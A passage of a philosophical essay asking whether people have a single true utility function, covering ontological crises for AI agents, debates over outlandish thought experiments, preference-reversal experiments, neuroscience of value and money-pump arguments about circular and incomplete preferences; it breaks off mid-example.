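So far the measures have been real and only their weights have been in doubt. Another reader of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* suspected a worse problem, that the measures might not refer to anything real, and quoted an example from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and decision theory. A robot models the world as a flat grid of cells, each with a built-in colour. Its utility function counts blue cells as bad, and it predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour. Dai asks what the robot wants, given that the world contains no such cells.

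The robot acts to reduce the number of blue cells in its model, but this description of its behaviour doesn't rank states of the real world. To translate "blue cell" into physics, we have to choose between surfaces that reflect blue light and anything that makes the robot's camera register blue. A hologram of a blue ball counts as blue under the second translation but not the first, and the robot's programming gives no reason to prefer either.

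The reader then gave a human version. Suppose you want to maximise the total amount of happiness in the universe. There may be no such total, because people's happiness can't be added up if no fact determines how one person's happiness compares with another's. In that case, you are in the robot's position.

De Blanc (2011) discusses the same difficulty for artificial agents. An agent whose utility function depends on temperature can restate its goal in terms of atoms when it learns that temperature depends on their movement. But atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined in quantum physics, and the agent's next theory may not mention them. Defining utility entirely in terms of what the agent perceives avoids the problem, because the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same whichever theory it adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, takes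 this approach and maximises a reward signal. A person whose utility was defined this way would have no reason to refuse Nozick's experience machine. For people who do refuse it, this solution would therefore replace their values rather than translate them into the new theory.

Yudkowsky offers a different answer in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article for the online encyclopaedia Arbital. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, even where nobody can feel it. Then physicists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People could despair, thinking that the universe contains only moving particles and no real warmth, or they could conclude that warmth exists and is made of this motion. Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction as a default. If something people value turns out to consist of certain parts, he thinks they should feel about those parts as they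 felt about the whole. One way to apply the rule is to ask what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that it was upsetting.

The rule works well for heat, because the motion of particles explains nearly everything people believed about warmth. Yudkowsky admits that other rescues are harder. People who valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as a single thing would discover that the two are unrelated. They might go on valuing both or decide that only the heat of fires had ever mattered. Happiness could be a similar case if satisfaction and joy have as little in common physically as the two kinds of heat.

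Yudkowsky also concedes that consistency can't justify a rescue. A person who is confused about warmth could consistently become someone who values the motion of particles or someone who no longer cares about warmth, and neither would have reason to envy the other. Yudkowsky can only appeal to the confused person's intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing. He applies the same reasoning to utility functions. According to Arbital, humans don't have coherent preferences over uncertain outcomes, and we should construct reasonably coherent ones from the preferences we do have because giving up would be worse. That may be good advice, but it treats a utility function as something people make out of their values. If several constructions would be equally reasonable, the sceptic can accept the advice and still deny that any of them was the true one all along.

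### Why some philosophers distrust outlandish cases

Philosophers have several reasons for distrusting strange thought experiments, and the reasons don't all support the sceptical view.

Furman, in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?*, says that thought experiments are useful because they remove distracting details, but that they may also remove relevant information. Frances Kamm, for example, has discussed a machine that saves a child when someone puts in $500. The description omits who built the machine, why the child needs saving and what the child's parents think. With a real charity, such details could change what a donor ought to do.

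Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, thinks this difficulty goes beyond an author's carelessness. Particularists hold that a feature can count in favour of an act in one situation and not in another, and that general principles therefore can't capture morality. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, he asks whether a real case that shares every feature that mattered in an imaginary one must get the same verdict, however else the two differ. He thinks it is hopeless to extract principles from the imaginary case and apply them to the real one. At most, the imaginary case can show an importance that a feature can have, and may have in the real case too. Kamm's machine might remind a donor that the cost to her can matter, but it wouldn't show how much it matters in her own case. Jackson reports that Dancy treats cases as a "checklist" of features that might be relevant,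 and finds this role too small because going over cases can also lead people to appreciate something morally new.

Missing detail in the description of a case doesn't make our values indeterminate. The question "How much does a house cost?" has no answer until someone says which house, but each house may still have a definite price. Similarly, a person who can't say what she thinks of a vaguely described case might have a clear view of every fully described version of it.

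Kathleen Wilkes had a different worry in *Real People* (1988), a book about personal identity. Philosophers had asked what we would say if people could split in two like amoebae. Wilkes held that a thought experiment, like a real experiment, should change one factor against a known background. But if people regularly split, marriage, property, promises and punishment would all be different, and we have no idea how different. Lenders have always been able to use our concept of the same person to identify who owes them money, because borrowers don't divide. If a man borrowed $1,000 and then divided into two men, the concept might have no correct application to them. In that case, learning more about the two men would not settle which one borrowed the money.

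Wilkes's argument supports the sceptic's view because it implies that there is no answer to discover. But it applies only when the concepts we use to describe a case lose their usual meaning. That may happen if we imagine a person dividing. A case in which a very large number of people have dust in their eyes probably isn't affected, because "person", "dust" and "eye" all mean what they usually do.

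A third worry is that people judge strange cases badly. In a 2011 paper on outlandish imaginary cases, the philosopher Jakob Elster distinguished the complaint that moral principles are meant to guide action in our own world from the complaint that we are unable to apply our moral intuitions to very different worlds. Edouard Machery defends a broader version of the second complaint in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He thinks philosophical cases typically describe unusual situations, separate features that normally go together, and contain vivid but irrelevant details. He also cites experiments in which people's judgements changed with their background or with how the researchers presented the case. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about most such cases.

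A question can have a right answer even if people judge it unreliably. A thermometer that fails above 100 degrees doesn't show that hotter things have no temperature. But temperature exists independently of the thermometer, and people's values may not be independent of their judgements in the same way. According to idealising subjectivists, a person's values depend on the attitudes she would have in improved conditions. If her judgements about a strange case remained erratic even then, there would be no further fact for her to get wrong, and the erratic judgements would show that her values were indeterminate, not that she was unreliable. Machery's evidence concerns people in ordinary conditions, so it leaves open whether reflection would make their judgements more consistent.

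Defenders of imaginary cases reply that these worries count against particular cases, not against the method. In *How to Use Imaginary Cases in Normative Theory*, Dowding borrows social science's distinction between internal and external validity. An experiment is internally valid if it tests what the researcher thinks it tests, and externally valid if its result also holds in other situations. Wilkes's objection mainly concerns internal validity, and Dancy's concerns external validity. Dowding asks critics to explain which kind of validity a case lacks in the argument that uses it. Stoner and Swartwood defend fanciful examples in a similar way.

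### Similar minds and converging views

The mathematical argument about the child has a gap. Infinitely many rules fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but nearly everyone continues it with 10, because human minds find the same rules natural. People have very similar brains, so they may also apply "happy" and "good" to new cases in similar ways. If every normal learner would apply a word to a new case in the same way, it is reasonable to say that the word's meaning already included that use.

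Small differences in values may also matter less than the picture of diverging train lines suggests. Suppose two people can each choose any non-negative amounts of x and y that add up to at most 100. One gives x a weight of 0.51 and y a weight of 0.49, and the other does the reverse. The first would choose 100 of x and none of y, and the second would choose 100 of y and none of x. But by the second person's standard, the first person's choice scores 49, only about 4 per cent below the best possible score of 51.

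This result depends on her being willing to give up any amount of one good for enough of the other. If a life is worthless without both satisfaction and joy, so that its value is x multiplied by y, the choice of 100 and 0 is worth nothing to her. Many people react to Alexander's extreme futures in this way, and think a universe of pleasure without friendship or knowledge would be worth far less than 96 per cent of what they wanted.

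People who expect human values to agree also point out that moral opinion has converged on some important questions, such as slavery, even though modern life is very different from the conditions in which our ancestors evolved. They expect more agreement on such questions than on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and they note that people who prefer different flavours can live different lives.

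The history is evidence against the idea that values diverge as soon as circumstances change, but it is less informative about extreme hypotheticals. Abolitionists asked people to see slaves as human beings with families and hopes, which extended judgements people already made about their neighbours. We cannot extend familiar judgements in a similar way to decide whether to fill a galaxy with barely happy people. People also cannot each go their own way on that question, because someone who thinks such a galaxy would be a tragedy will mind it just as much if it is far away. Countries that trade, study and argue together might also come to agree for reasons largely unrelated to what each person's values implied beforehand.

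Another comment on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* argues instead that new technology changes the moral situations people face, so they have to develop new norms. On this view, the rules of a sixteenth-century Scottish barony have become incomparable with ours rather than false, and they are of little help with factory farming. If that is right, people who later agree about a new problem may have worked out an answer together where none existed.

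### Moral facts that don't depend on us

Alexander says his problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on what we mean by it. A moral realist, who thinks moral truths hold regardless of what anyone believes, can agree that many systems fit our familiar judgements but reply that at most one of them is true. In the same way, astronomers once had several theories that fitted the visible motions of the planets, and this didn't make the motions indeterminate.

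Some realists compare "good" with "healthy". People learned to recognise health from clear examples long before they knew how the body worked, and doctors later discovered that some people who had seemed healthy were not. The examples pointed to something real, and its nature determined the answer in unclear cases. Two learners with different ideas of health could therefore be talking about the same thing, and at least one of them could be wrong. If goodness is like this, Alexander's two children can be talking about the same thing without sharing a rule, as long as they learned from examples of the same property. But this requires the clear examples to have a single property in common, and the use of "hot" for both chilli peppers and fires shows how a word can fail to pick one out.

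The philosopher Thomas Pogge connected this dispute to thought experiments when someone asked on a public website whether contrived examples lead ethics astray. Pogge (2007) replied that the answer depends on what we take morality to be. If it is a timeless system that covers all agents, it has to deal with bizarre cases too, but if it is made for the kind of life we lead, it needn't cover worlds in which nobody will ever live.

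Moral realism may mean that a moral question has an answer even when our values don't supply one, but it doesn't give each person a true utility function. Suppose it is a fact that a small, flourishing population is better than a vast one with lives barely worth living. A woman whose own attitudes give no answer would then be ignorant of a moral truth that she could learn. Learning it wouldn't show her what she had valued before, because her attitudes had given no answer.

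## The view that preferences are formed in the act of choosing

Some psychologists think that many of our preferences are constructed, meaning that we form them while answering a question, even an ordinary one. People who doubt that our values extend to strange futures usually still grant that a woman with no view about vast populations may know which of two lottery tickets she would rather have. These psychologists don't grant even that, and much of their evidence comes from simple bets with known odds and prizes.

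### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, describe three experiments with pairs of bets such as these:

- Safe bet: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

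The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined being offered such pairs and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. That price should be the amount of money they value as much as the bet, so anyone with a utility function should set a higher price on the bet they prefer.

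Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. The average was about 3 whether or not they later reversed the preference, so they weren't reversing only when they hardly cared which bet they got.

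Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether carelessness could explain the pattern. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, reports the wrong preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing, and makes the two kinds of mistake independently.

1. The student chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher with probability p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).
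2. The student chooses the long shot but prices the safe bet higher with probability pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.
3. If we write down the probabilities of the two consistent patterns as well and solve for p using the observed frequencies, we get p(1 − p) ≈ 0.29. No probability satisfies this, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.
4. The closest possible value is p = 1/2, which makes the two kinds of reversal equally likely. In the experiment, they made up 42.5 per cent and 3.1 per cent of the responses.

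Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but usually not by enough. Starting from $4 does little harm when winning is almost certain, but starting from $16 when winning is unlikely leads to a price that is far too high. Someone choosing between two bets can compare odds with odds and prizes with prizes, so she doesn't start from one amount and adjust it.

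The second experiment supports this explanation. It used 49 pairs of bets and asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, which made reversals less common. Students chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss and 34 per cent of the time when it had the smaller, but the difference in losses had no such effect on their prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but had almost no effect on choices. If choices and prices came from the same utilities, a feature that affected one should have affected the other.

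In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still made the predicted reversal at least once. The experimenter then tried to talk them out of it, if necessary by showing how he could exploit them. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $4. She has lost $3 without playing either bet, and he can repeat the trades.

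Six of the eleven changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this trap. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. The nine resemble Savage, who revised his choices between Allais's gambles. But Savage persuaded himself, while these students faced an interviewer who became more insistent the longer they held out. Their new answers may reflect what they had wanted all along, or only how they settled the argument with the interviewer.

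### A casino, sceptical economists and a survey that changed its answers

Students might think harder if they had chosen to gamble with their own money. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks. The 44 people who completed it included seven dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Their results ranged from a gain of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75.

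Players chose the safe bet from a favourable pair 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safe bet only 10 per cent of the time.

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which were the good ones with wins and losses swapped. The long shot was now more likely than not to bring a small win, but otherwise it brought a big loss. Players could pay the dealer to take a bet from them. They chose the long shot from an unfavourable pair 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76 per cent) they then priced it below the bet they had rejected. This rules out two mundane explanations of the original result. Players might ask high prices because they love gambling and want to keep and play their bets, or because they are used to haggling. Either tendency would have made reversals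 less common among the unfavourable bets. The figures leave out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, in which players thought one bet was worth having and the other worth paying to avoid.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott say in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted despite their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) recount.

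Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found that the reversals occur mainly because people rank the same bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them, and in particular because they overprice long shots. They suggested that prizes weigh more heavily in pricing because prizes and prices are both sums of money. They concluded that economists couldn't fully explain the reversals by giving up an axiom of expected utility, such as independence or transitivity, while keeping the idea that people consult a single set of preferences.

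Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a related effect in 2003. They asked people whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits tended to offer more, but people still offered more for the better of two similar goods, whatever their digits. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because the comparisons made sense even though an irrelevant number had influenced the overall level of prices. Other researchers have since found weaker effects when repeating such experiments, so the evidence that people's prices are arbitrary is less secure than the evidence for reversals.

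In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried something similar with moral opinions. People marked how far they agreed with a list of moral statements, and the researchers secretly reversed the meaning of some statements before asking them to explain their answers. Many people didn't notice, and some argued for the opposite of the position they had marked. This effect is called choice blindness. It suggests that a fluent defence of a moral position is poor evidence that the speaker held it beforehand. She may still have had a position, though, and trusted the form more than her memory.

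### Whether practice uncovers a preference or creates one

In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded from the reversals that attempts to infer utility functions from bids or choices "should be regarded with suspicion", because the results were likely to change with the type of answer. After the casino experiment, they warned that people under strain use strategies that can do an injustice to their "underlying system of values". At that point they still assumed that people had such a system and that the prices they gave misrepresented it.

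They later became known for a more radical position, which Hayden and Niv describe in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* as the claim that people construct preferences when asked, rather than drawing them from any internal value function. The reversals fit both positions. If a bathroom scale gives two different readings, the scale may be faulty, and the readings don't show that the person standing on it has no weight. Accepting the radical position requires a further reason to think that people have no stable underlying preference.

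In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, people have coherent preferences that their decisions don't always reveal. They are easily biased in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough practice and something at stake, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect their underlying preferences.

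The best evidence for Plott comes from auctions. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in a second-price auction, which gives bidders a reason to state what the item is worth to them. People saw the results of each round immediately. They made the usual reversals in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices, and neither kind of reversal was more common than the other. People who priced the bets individually, without an auction, did not end up with the same results after five rounds.

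That last finding is a problem for Plott, because if practice helps people discover their preferences, it should lead to the same preferences in an auction as in individual pricing. Bidders in an auction also learn what other people think a bet is worth, and may adjust their own bids to match. Sugden reports that he and his colleagues ran tests in the late 1990s and early 2000s and often found that people kept violating expected utility theory after repeated experience with real money, sometimes in markets.

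Kahneman objected to Plott's method as well as his conclusion. He thought psychologists have to explain why practised people choose consistently, and can't simply attribute that consistency to rational preferences they had all along. He compared this to judging distance. People overestimate distances in fog because they take blur as a sign that something is far away, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. A theory that explained only the mistakes, and took accurate vision for granted, would miss this.

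Even if Plott is right, his argument depends on feedback, and some choices provide much more of it than others. Someone who buys lunch near her office every day soon finds out which sandwich she likes. A gambler who overprices long shots will see many of them lose. But most people choose a career only a few times, and by the time they know how a choice turned out, the work may have changed what they want from a career.

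People get no feedback on their choices in extreme hypotheticals. Nobody can spend a week in Nozick's machine and then decide whether to go back, and anyone who did plug in would not know that her experiences were unreal. Trying out a world wouldn't help with the Repugnant Conclusion either. A person who lived in the enormous population would learn what it is like to have a life barely worth living, but not whether trillions of such lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. So the discovered preference hypothesis gives us some reason to believe that people have settled preferences about sandwiches and small bets, but very little reason to believe they have them about these cases.

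### Preferences about how to be asked

Kahneman described a position between Plott's and the radical one in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought people's choices depend on context, but that people also have views about which context brings out their "true self". For example, they may feel that they express themselves better when they are calm and have time to think.

He gave the example of someone who arrives at a theatre and finds she has lost either her ticket or its price in cash. Many people would buy a ticket after losing the cash but not after losing the first ticket. Kahneman and Tversky asked people both questions, one right after the other. Those asked about the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying when asked about the lost cash, whereas those asked about the cash first still chose to buy when asked about the lost ticket. Kahneman took this to mean that people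 consider it better to think of the problem as a loss of money.

In another problem, people choose between public health programmes, and many reverse their choice when the experimenter describes the same results as lives lost instead of lives saved. When Kahneman and Tversky pointed out the contradiction, people were dumbfounded, and neither description seemed to reveal what they really preferred. Kahneman concluded that the true self has no answer to some questions.

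Kahneman acknowledged that these observations were informal. But if they are right, people can have real preferences about some questions without having a complete ranking. Sugden doubts that people have a consistent view even of which context is best, since their answer may change with the context. The disagreement between Kahneman and Sugden matters to economists who want to recover people's true preferences from inconsistent choices.

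### The search for a value signal in the brain

If the brain calculated a value for every option and people chose the option with the highest value, Plott's underlying preferences would have a physical basis. The odd prices that people set in experiments would then be inaccurate reports of real preferences. Some neuroscientists think they have found brain signals that represent such values.

Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on rationality and AI, summarised the case for a common scale of value in the brain around 2011 in *The Neuroscience of Desire*. A shopper can choose between apples and oranges, although they differ in taste, texture and price. On this account, the brain combines these features into a single measure of subjective value, a "common currency" for comparing any two options. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006 that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region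 just above the eyes, encode economic value. In 2008 they reported that the signal for an option stayed the same when the other options on offer changed, as expected if it represents the option's own value. By the time Muehlhauser wrote, more than a dozen studies had found signs of a common scale in the brains of humans and other primates.

Researchers disagreed about whether the brain's several valuation systems can produce conflicting results or all feed into one final valuation. Muehlhauser thought the question was close but leaned towards a single final valuation, a view the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher had defended.

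Another suggestion from the same period builds on a theory that three systems contribute to choice:

- A model-based system works out where an action will lead and how much the person or animal wants that result.
- A model-free system repeats whatever has worked before. An animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese will go on pressing it for a while after someone has poisoned the cheese.
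- A Pavlovian system produces built-in reactions, such as moving towards food, even when an experimenter has arranged things so that the food moves away from an animal that approaches it.

People might decide on reflection that only the model-based system represents their values. If so, it could contain a "hidden" utility function that would appear if the other two systems didn't interfere. But nobody had shown that the values in the model-based system are consistent with one another. Discarding the other two systems may also be a mistake, because love and friendship might depend on them. Neural recordings can't settle which system represents a person's values, so supporters of this idea would still have to rely mostly on reflection.

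Hayden and Niv deny that the brain normally uses a common currency. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with the value of what is on offer. But attention, the vigour of a movement and the plan to make it also vary with value, so the neurons may be signalling one of these instead. They also point out that researchers can't measure value directly, so they infer it from choices, which reflect other things too, such as a habit of pressing the same button.

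They add that people can make sensible choices without calculating values. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car doesn't need to work out what each is worth. In one alternative, the priority heuristic, people compare options on one feature at a time and stop at the first big difference. This can explain the common answers to Allais's problem. In a simple version, a person looks first at the worst results, then at the chances of getting them, and then at the best results. The worst result of Gamble 1 is $500,000 and the worst of Gamble 2 is nothing, so she stops there and takes Gamble 1. Gambles 3 and 4 can both pay nothing, and the chances of that are 89 and 90 per cent, too small a difference to matter. So she compares the best results and takes Gamble 4 for its $2,500,000. She makes both choices by the same rule, but no utility function fits them.

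Hayden and Niv think the brain can calculate values when it has to, but that this is probably not its usual way of choosing. Their argument doesn't rule out a utility function that only describes a person's choices. The economist Milton Friedman compared consumers to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the geometry without having to know it. A person with no value signal in her brain could still choose so consistently that a utility function describes everything she does. The reversals are stronger evidence against such consistency than anything neuroscientists have found.

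### Several goals and no common scale

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, suggest that people and animals try to get closer to several goals at once, instead of maximising a single reward. They start with bodily needs. Suppose an animal is one unit short of food and three units short of water. If it treats these as perpendicular distances, it is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, units from its goal. A unit of food would reduce this to 3, and a unit of water would reduce it to about 2.2, so it drinks. Once it has drunk enough, it will prefer food. Juechems and Summerfield think people may treat money, health and moral worth in a similar way.

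The animal's goals stayed the same while its needs changed, though an observer who saw only its choices might conclude that it had changed its mind about food and water. The example therefore supports the view that values are stable. It even contains a single quantity, the distance from the goal, though the animal has to weigh hunger against thirst to calculate it.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, think that in many everyday choices people have no single scale for weighing one thing against another. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One scores 62 on a common citation measure and 4 out of 10 for teaching. The other scores 40 and 7. The university can tell who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but Walasek and Brown deny that there is a further scale of "academic quality" on which a 22-point lead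 in citations could outweigh a 3-point lead in teaching. They call research and teaching covering values, each of which allows comparisons only in its own terms.

If people can't add up different values, they may have to rely on rankings, which can make their preferences circular. Suppose there are three candidates and a third criterion, administration. The candidates rank Ann, Ben, Cat for research, Ben, Cat, Ann for teaching, and Cat, Ann, Ben for administration. Ann beats Ben on two of the three criteria, Ben beats Cat on two, and Cat beats Ann on two, so a committee that always prefers the candidate who wins on more criteria will never settle on one. Kenneth Arrow proved a general theorem about the difficulty of combining rankings, and Walasek and Brown argue from it that people who choose this way are bound to be inconsistent, as they are when they reverse their preferences.

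Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that people have no universal scale of value, but they argue that many puzzling findings would be less surprising if this were true. Still, people do seem to make some trade-offs between research and teaching. Hardly any committee would reject a brilliant researcher because her teaching rating was a tenth of a point lower. That suggests a rough rate of exchange, even if nobody could state it to the nearest point.

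### What follows if people construct their preferences

A preference can be constructed in the act of choosing and still follow from what a person already cares about, so constructing a preference doesn't mean the person could have constructed any other. Similarly, most people don't have the product of 17 and 24 stored in memory and have to work it out when asked. They still get 408 whether they start with the tens or the units, because the rules of multiplication determine the answer.

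Two reasonable methods gave different answers about the bets, and Lichtenstein and Slovic made this likely by pairing bets that were worth nearly the same on average. If they had asked people to choose between winning $4 and losing $4, the method would hardly have mattered. The people in Ariely's experiment were similarly consistent about which goods were better, even though their digits affected the prices they gave. Someone can be sure that she prefers health to illness and honesty to fraud without having a fixed view about how much money would make up for a slightly worse commute.

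Stable values of this kind rule out many answers but leave more than one open. A woman who loves her children and cares about strangers won't let a stranger drown to spare her child a cold. But if someone asks what share of her income she should give away, she may name one figure when she thinks first about her children's future and another when she thinks first about famine. Both figures reflect things she cares about. To have a true utility function, she would also need a fixed rate of exchange between her children's interests and those of strangers, one that didn't depend on which she thought of first.

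## Does rationality require a single utility function?

A woman who has no fixed rate for trading off her children's interests against those of strangers may still have a reason to adopt one. Many decision theorists argue that people whose preferences fit no utility function would, in some situations, pay for something they could have kept for free. If that is irrational, everyone has a reason to form preferences that fit a utility function, whatever they value now.

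### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts:

- A: a full professorship with a salary of $5,000.
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000.

Suppose an academic prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher-ranked post pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer him C again. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump.

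The academic has done badly by one of his own preferences, because he prefers contract A with the $60 to contract A without it. This is true even though he wanted every exchange and might therefore say that he has lost nothing.

A little foresight would protect him. Suppose he knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop as soon as he refuses one. He knows that if he held B, he would pay for A, so accepting B would leave him with A and $60 less. He would rather stop at C. So he pays $20 for C, which he prefers to what he had, and refuses B.

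Gustafsson gets round this by changing the offers. The dean now makes up to three, each only if the academic has refused the one before:

1. Pay $20 and keep A for good.
2. Exchange A for B at no charge.
3. Exchange A for C at no charge.

If the academic reached the last offer, he would take C. At offer 2 he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at offer 1 he is choosing between B and A less $20, and he pays if A is worth at least $20 more to him than B. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but he knows he wouldn't.

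The argument assumes that he knows about every offer in advance, predicts his own later choices correctly and considers only the options still open to him. It also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to this result in any possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson defends this assumption by arguing that whether people are rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet. The assumption matters most for extreme hypotheticals. A woman's preferences among populations of trillions might run in a circle, but nobody will ever be able to trade such populations with her, so a critic can point only to losses she would suffer in an imaginary world.

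### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is more controversial than the ban on circular preferences. Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory in 1962, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) recounts. Its defenders have often replied that people do eventually make choices. But *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage among those who argued against completeness as a requirement of rationality. Savage also discussed how hard it is to tell whether a person is indifferent between two options or can't rank them.

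A small improvement to one option can help to distinguish indifference between two options from an inability to rank them. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson discusses a comparison between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. If a woman is exactly indifferent between them, a $1,000 signing bonus from the law firm will make her prefer law. If she can't rank them, she may still be undecided with the bonus.

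Let A be the career in law, A+ that career with the bonus, and B the career as a clarinettist. She prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either. Suppose she holds A+ and someone offers her B for it. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A for B. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may accept again. She now has A, although she prefers A+, which she started with.

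Unlike the academic, she could simply have kept B, because nothing in her preferences makes her accept the last exchange. Gustafsson concedes that this is a poor way to exploit anybody. But he holds that a sequence of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices is irrational or the person's preferences already are. He blames the exchange of A+ for B, because by the time she exchanges B for A, A+ is no longer available and its loss is a sunk cost. In his view, she should keep A+ if she might later settle for A.

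This precaution protects her from the two exchanges, but Gustafsson has another sequence that exploits people who follow it. Suppose she starts with A, the career in law without a bonus. A trader makes up to four offers, each only if she has refused the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Exchange A for B.
4. Exchange A for B and pay $1 as well.

At offer 4 she might accept or refuse, since she can't rank the careers and a dollar doesn't change that. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with B less $1, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to B. So she would accept offer 3 as a precaution. Offer 2 is then a choice between A less $2 and B, and again she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with A less $2, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to A less $1. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $1, though she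 could have kept A for nothing.

She can avoid all of this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up A+ for B, she won't exchange B for A. In the sequence of four offers, she refuses to pay $1 and therefore also refuses to pay $2. She may then take B, but if she turns it down, she also turns down B with a $1 charge. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing. To follow this rule, she has to remember what she has refused and look far enough ahead to avoid giving up an option when everything that follows is worse. But she doesn't need to know which of two unranked options she will choose later.

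Whether the rule is legitimate depends on whether past choices may count in deciding what to choose now. Gustafsson thinks that only the options still available should guide a choice. He objects that people who avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan are irrational if they act against their own preference at the moment of choice. If they change their preferences to fit the plan, he takes this as a sign that the original preferences were at fault. The objection is strong against the academic, who would have to keep A when he could have C, which he prefers. It is weaker against the woman, who doesn't prefer A to B and so doesn't act against any preference when she keeps B.

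An observer would need a different utility function for each history to describe how she behaves under this rule. Once she has exchanged A+ for B, she behaves exactly as if she preferred B to A, so one could object that the rule has completed her preferences. But if she had started with the clarinet and a $1,000 bonus and exchanged them for law, the same rule would have made her behave as if she preferred law.

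### Which utility function?

Suppose Gustafsson is right about both circles and gaps. The academic can escape the dean by giving up any one of his three preferences, just as Broome's traveller could break his circle of preferences in three places. The woman can decide that music is worth more to her than any salary, that law is better even without the bonus, or that a bonus of exactly $600 would make her indifferent. Each decision would protect her equally well, so the threat of exploitation gives her no reason to choose one over another. A sound money-pump argument would therefore show that she needs some utility function, but not that a particular one was hers all along.

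Gustafsson thinks completeness requires only that people would rank any two options if they compared them, not that they already have an opinion about every pair. Similarly, a calculator can work out sums it hasn't stored. But if the woman would rank the careers differently depending on what she thought of first, she would have to settle on one way of comparing them to meet even this requirement.

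A money-pump argument also can't show that a utility function measures anything in a person's mind, because the argument concerns only which exchanges she would accept. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood points out that if the strengths of her preferences are psychological facts, a utility function might measure them even if her preferences are incomplete.

### Several utility functions at once

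Decision theorists can precisely describe preferences that have gaps by using a set of utility functions instead of one. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that doesn't assume completeness. In it, a person likes one lottery at least as much as another if and only if every function in her set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If one lottery has a higher expected utility under some functions and a lower one under others, she doesn't rank the two.

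We can apply this to gjm's comparison of an empty world with two populated ones, from the discussion of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. Suppose world X contains 80 happy people and 20 miserable ones, and world Y contains 70 happy people and 30 miserable ones. A woman is unsure how to weigh misery against happiness, and her set contains two utility functions.

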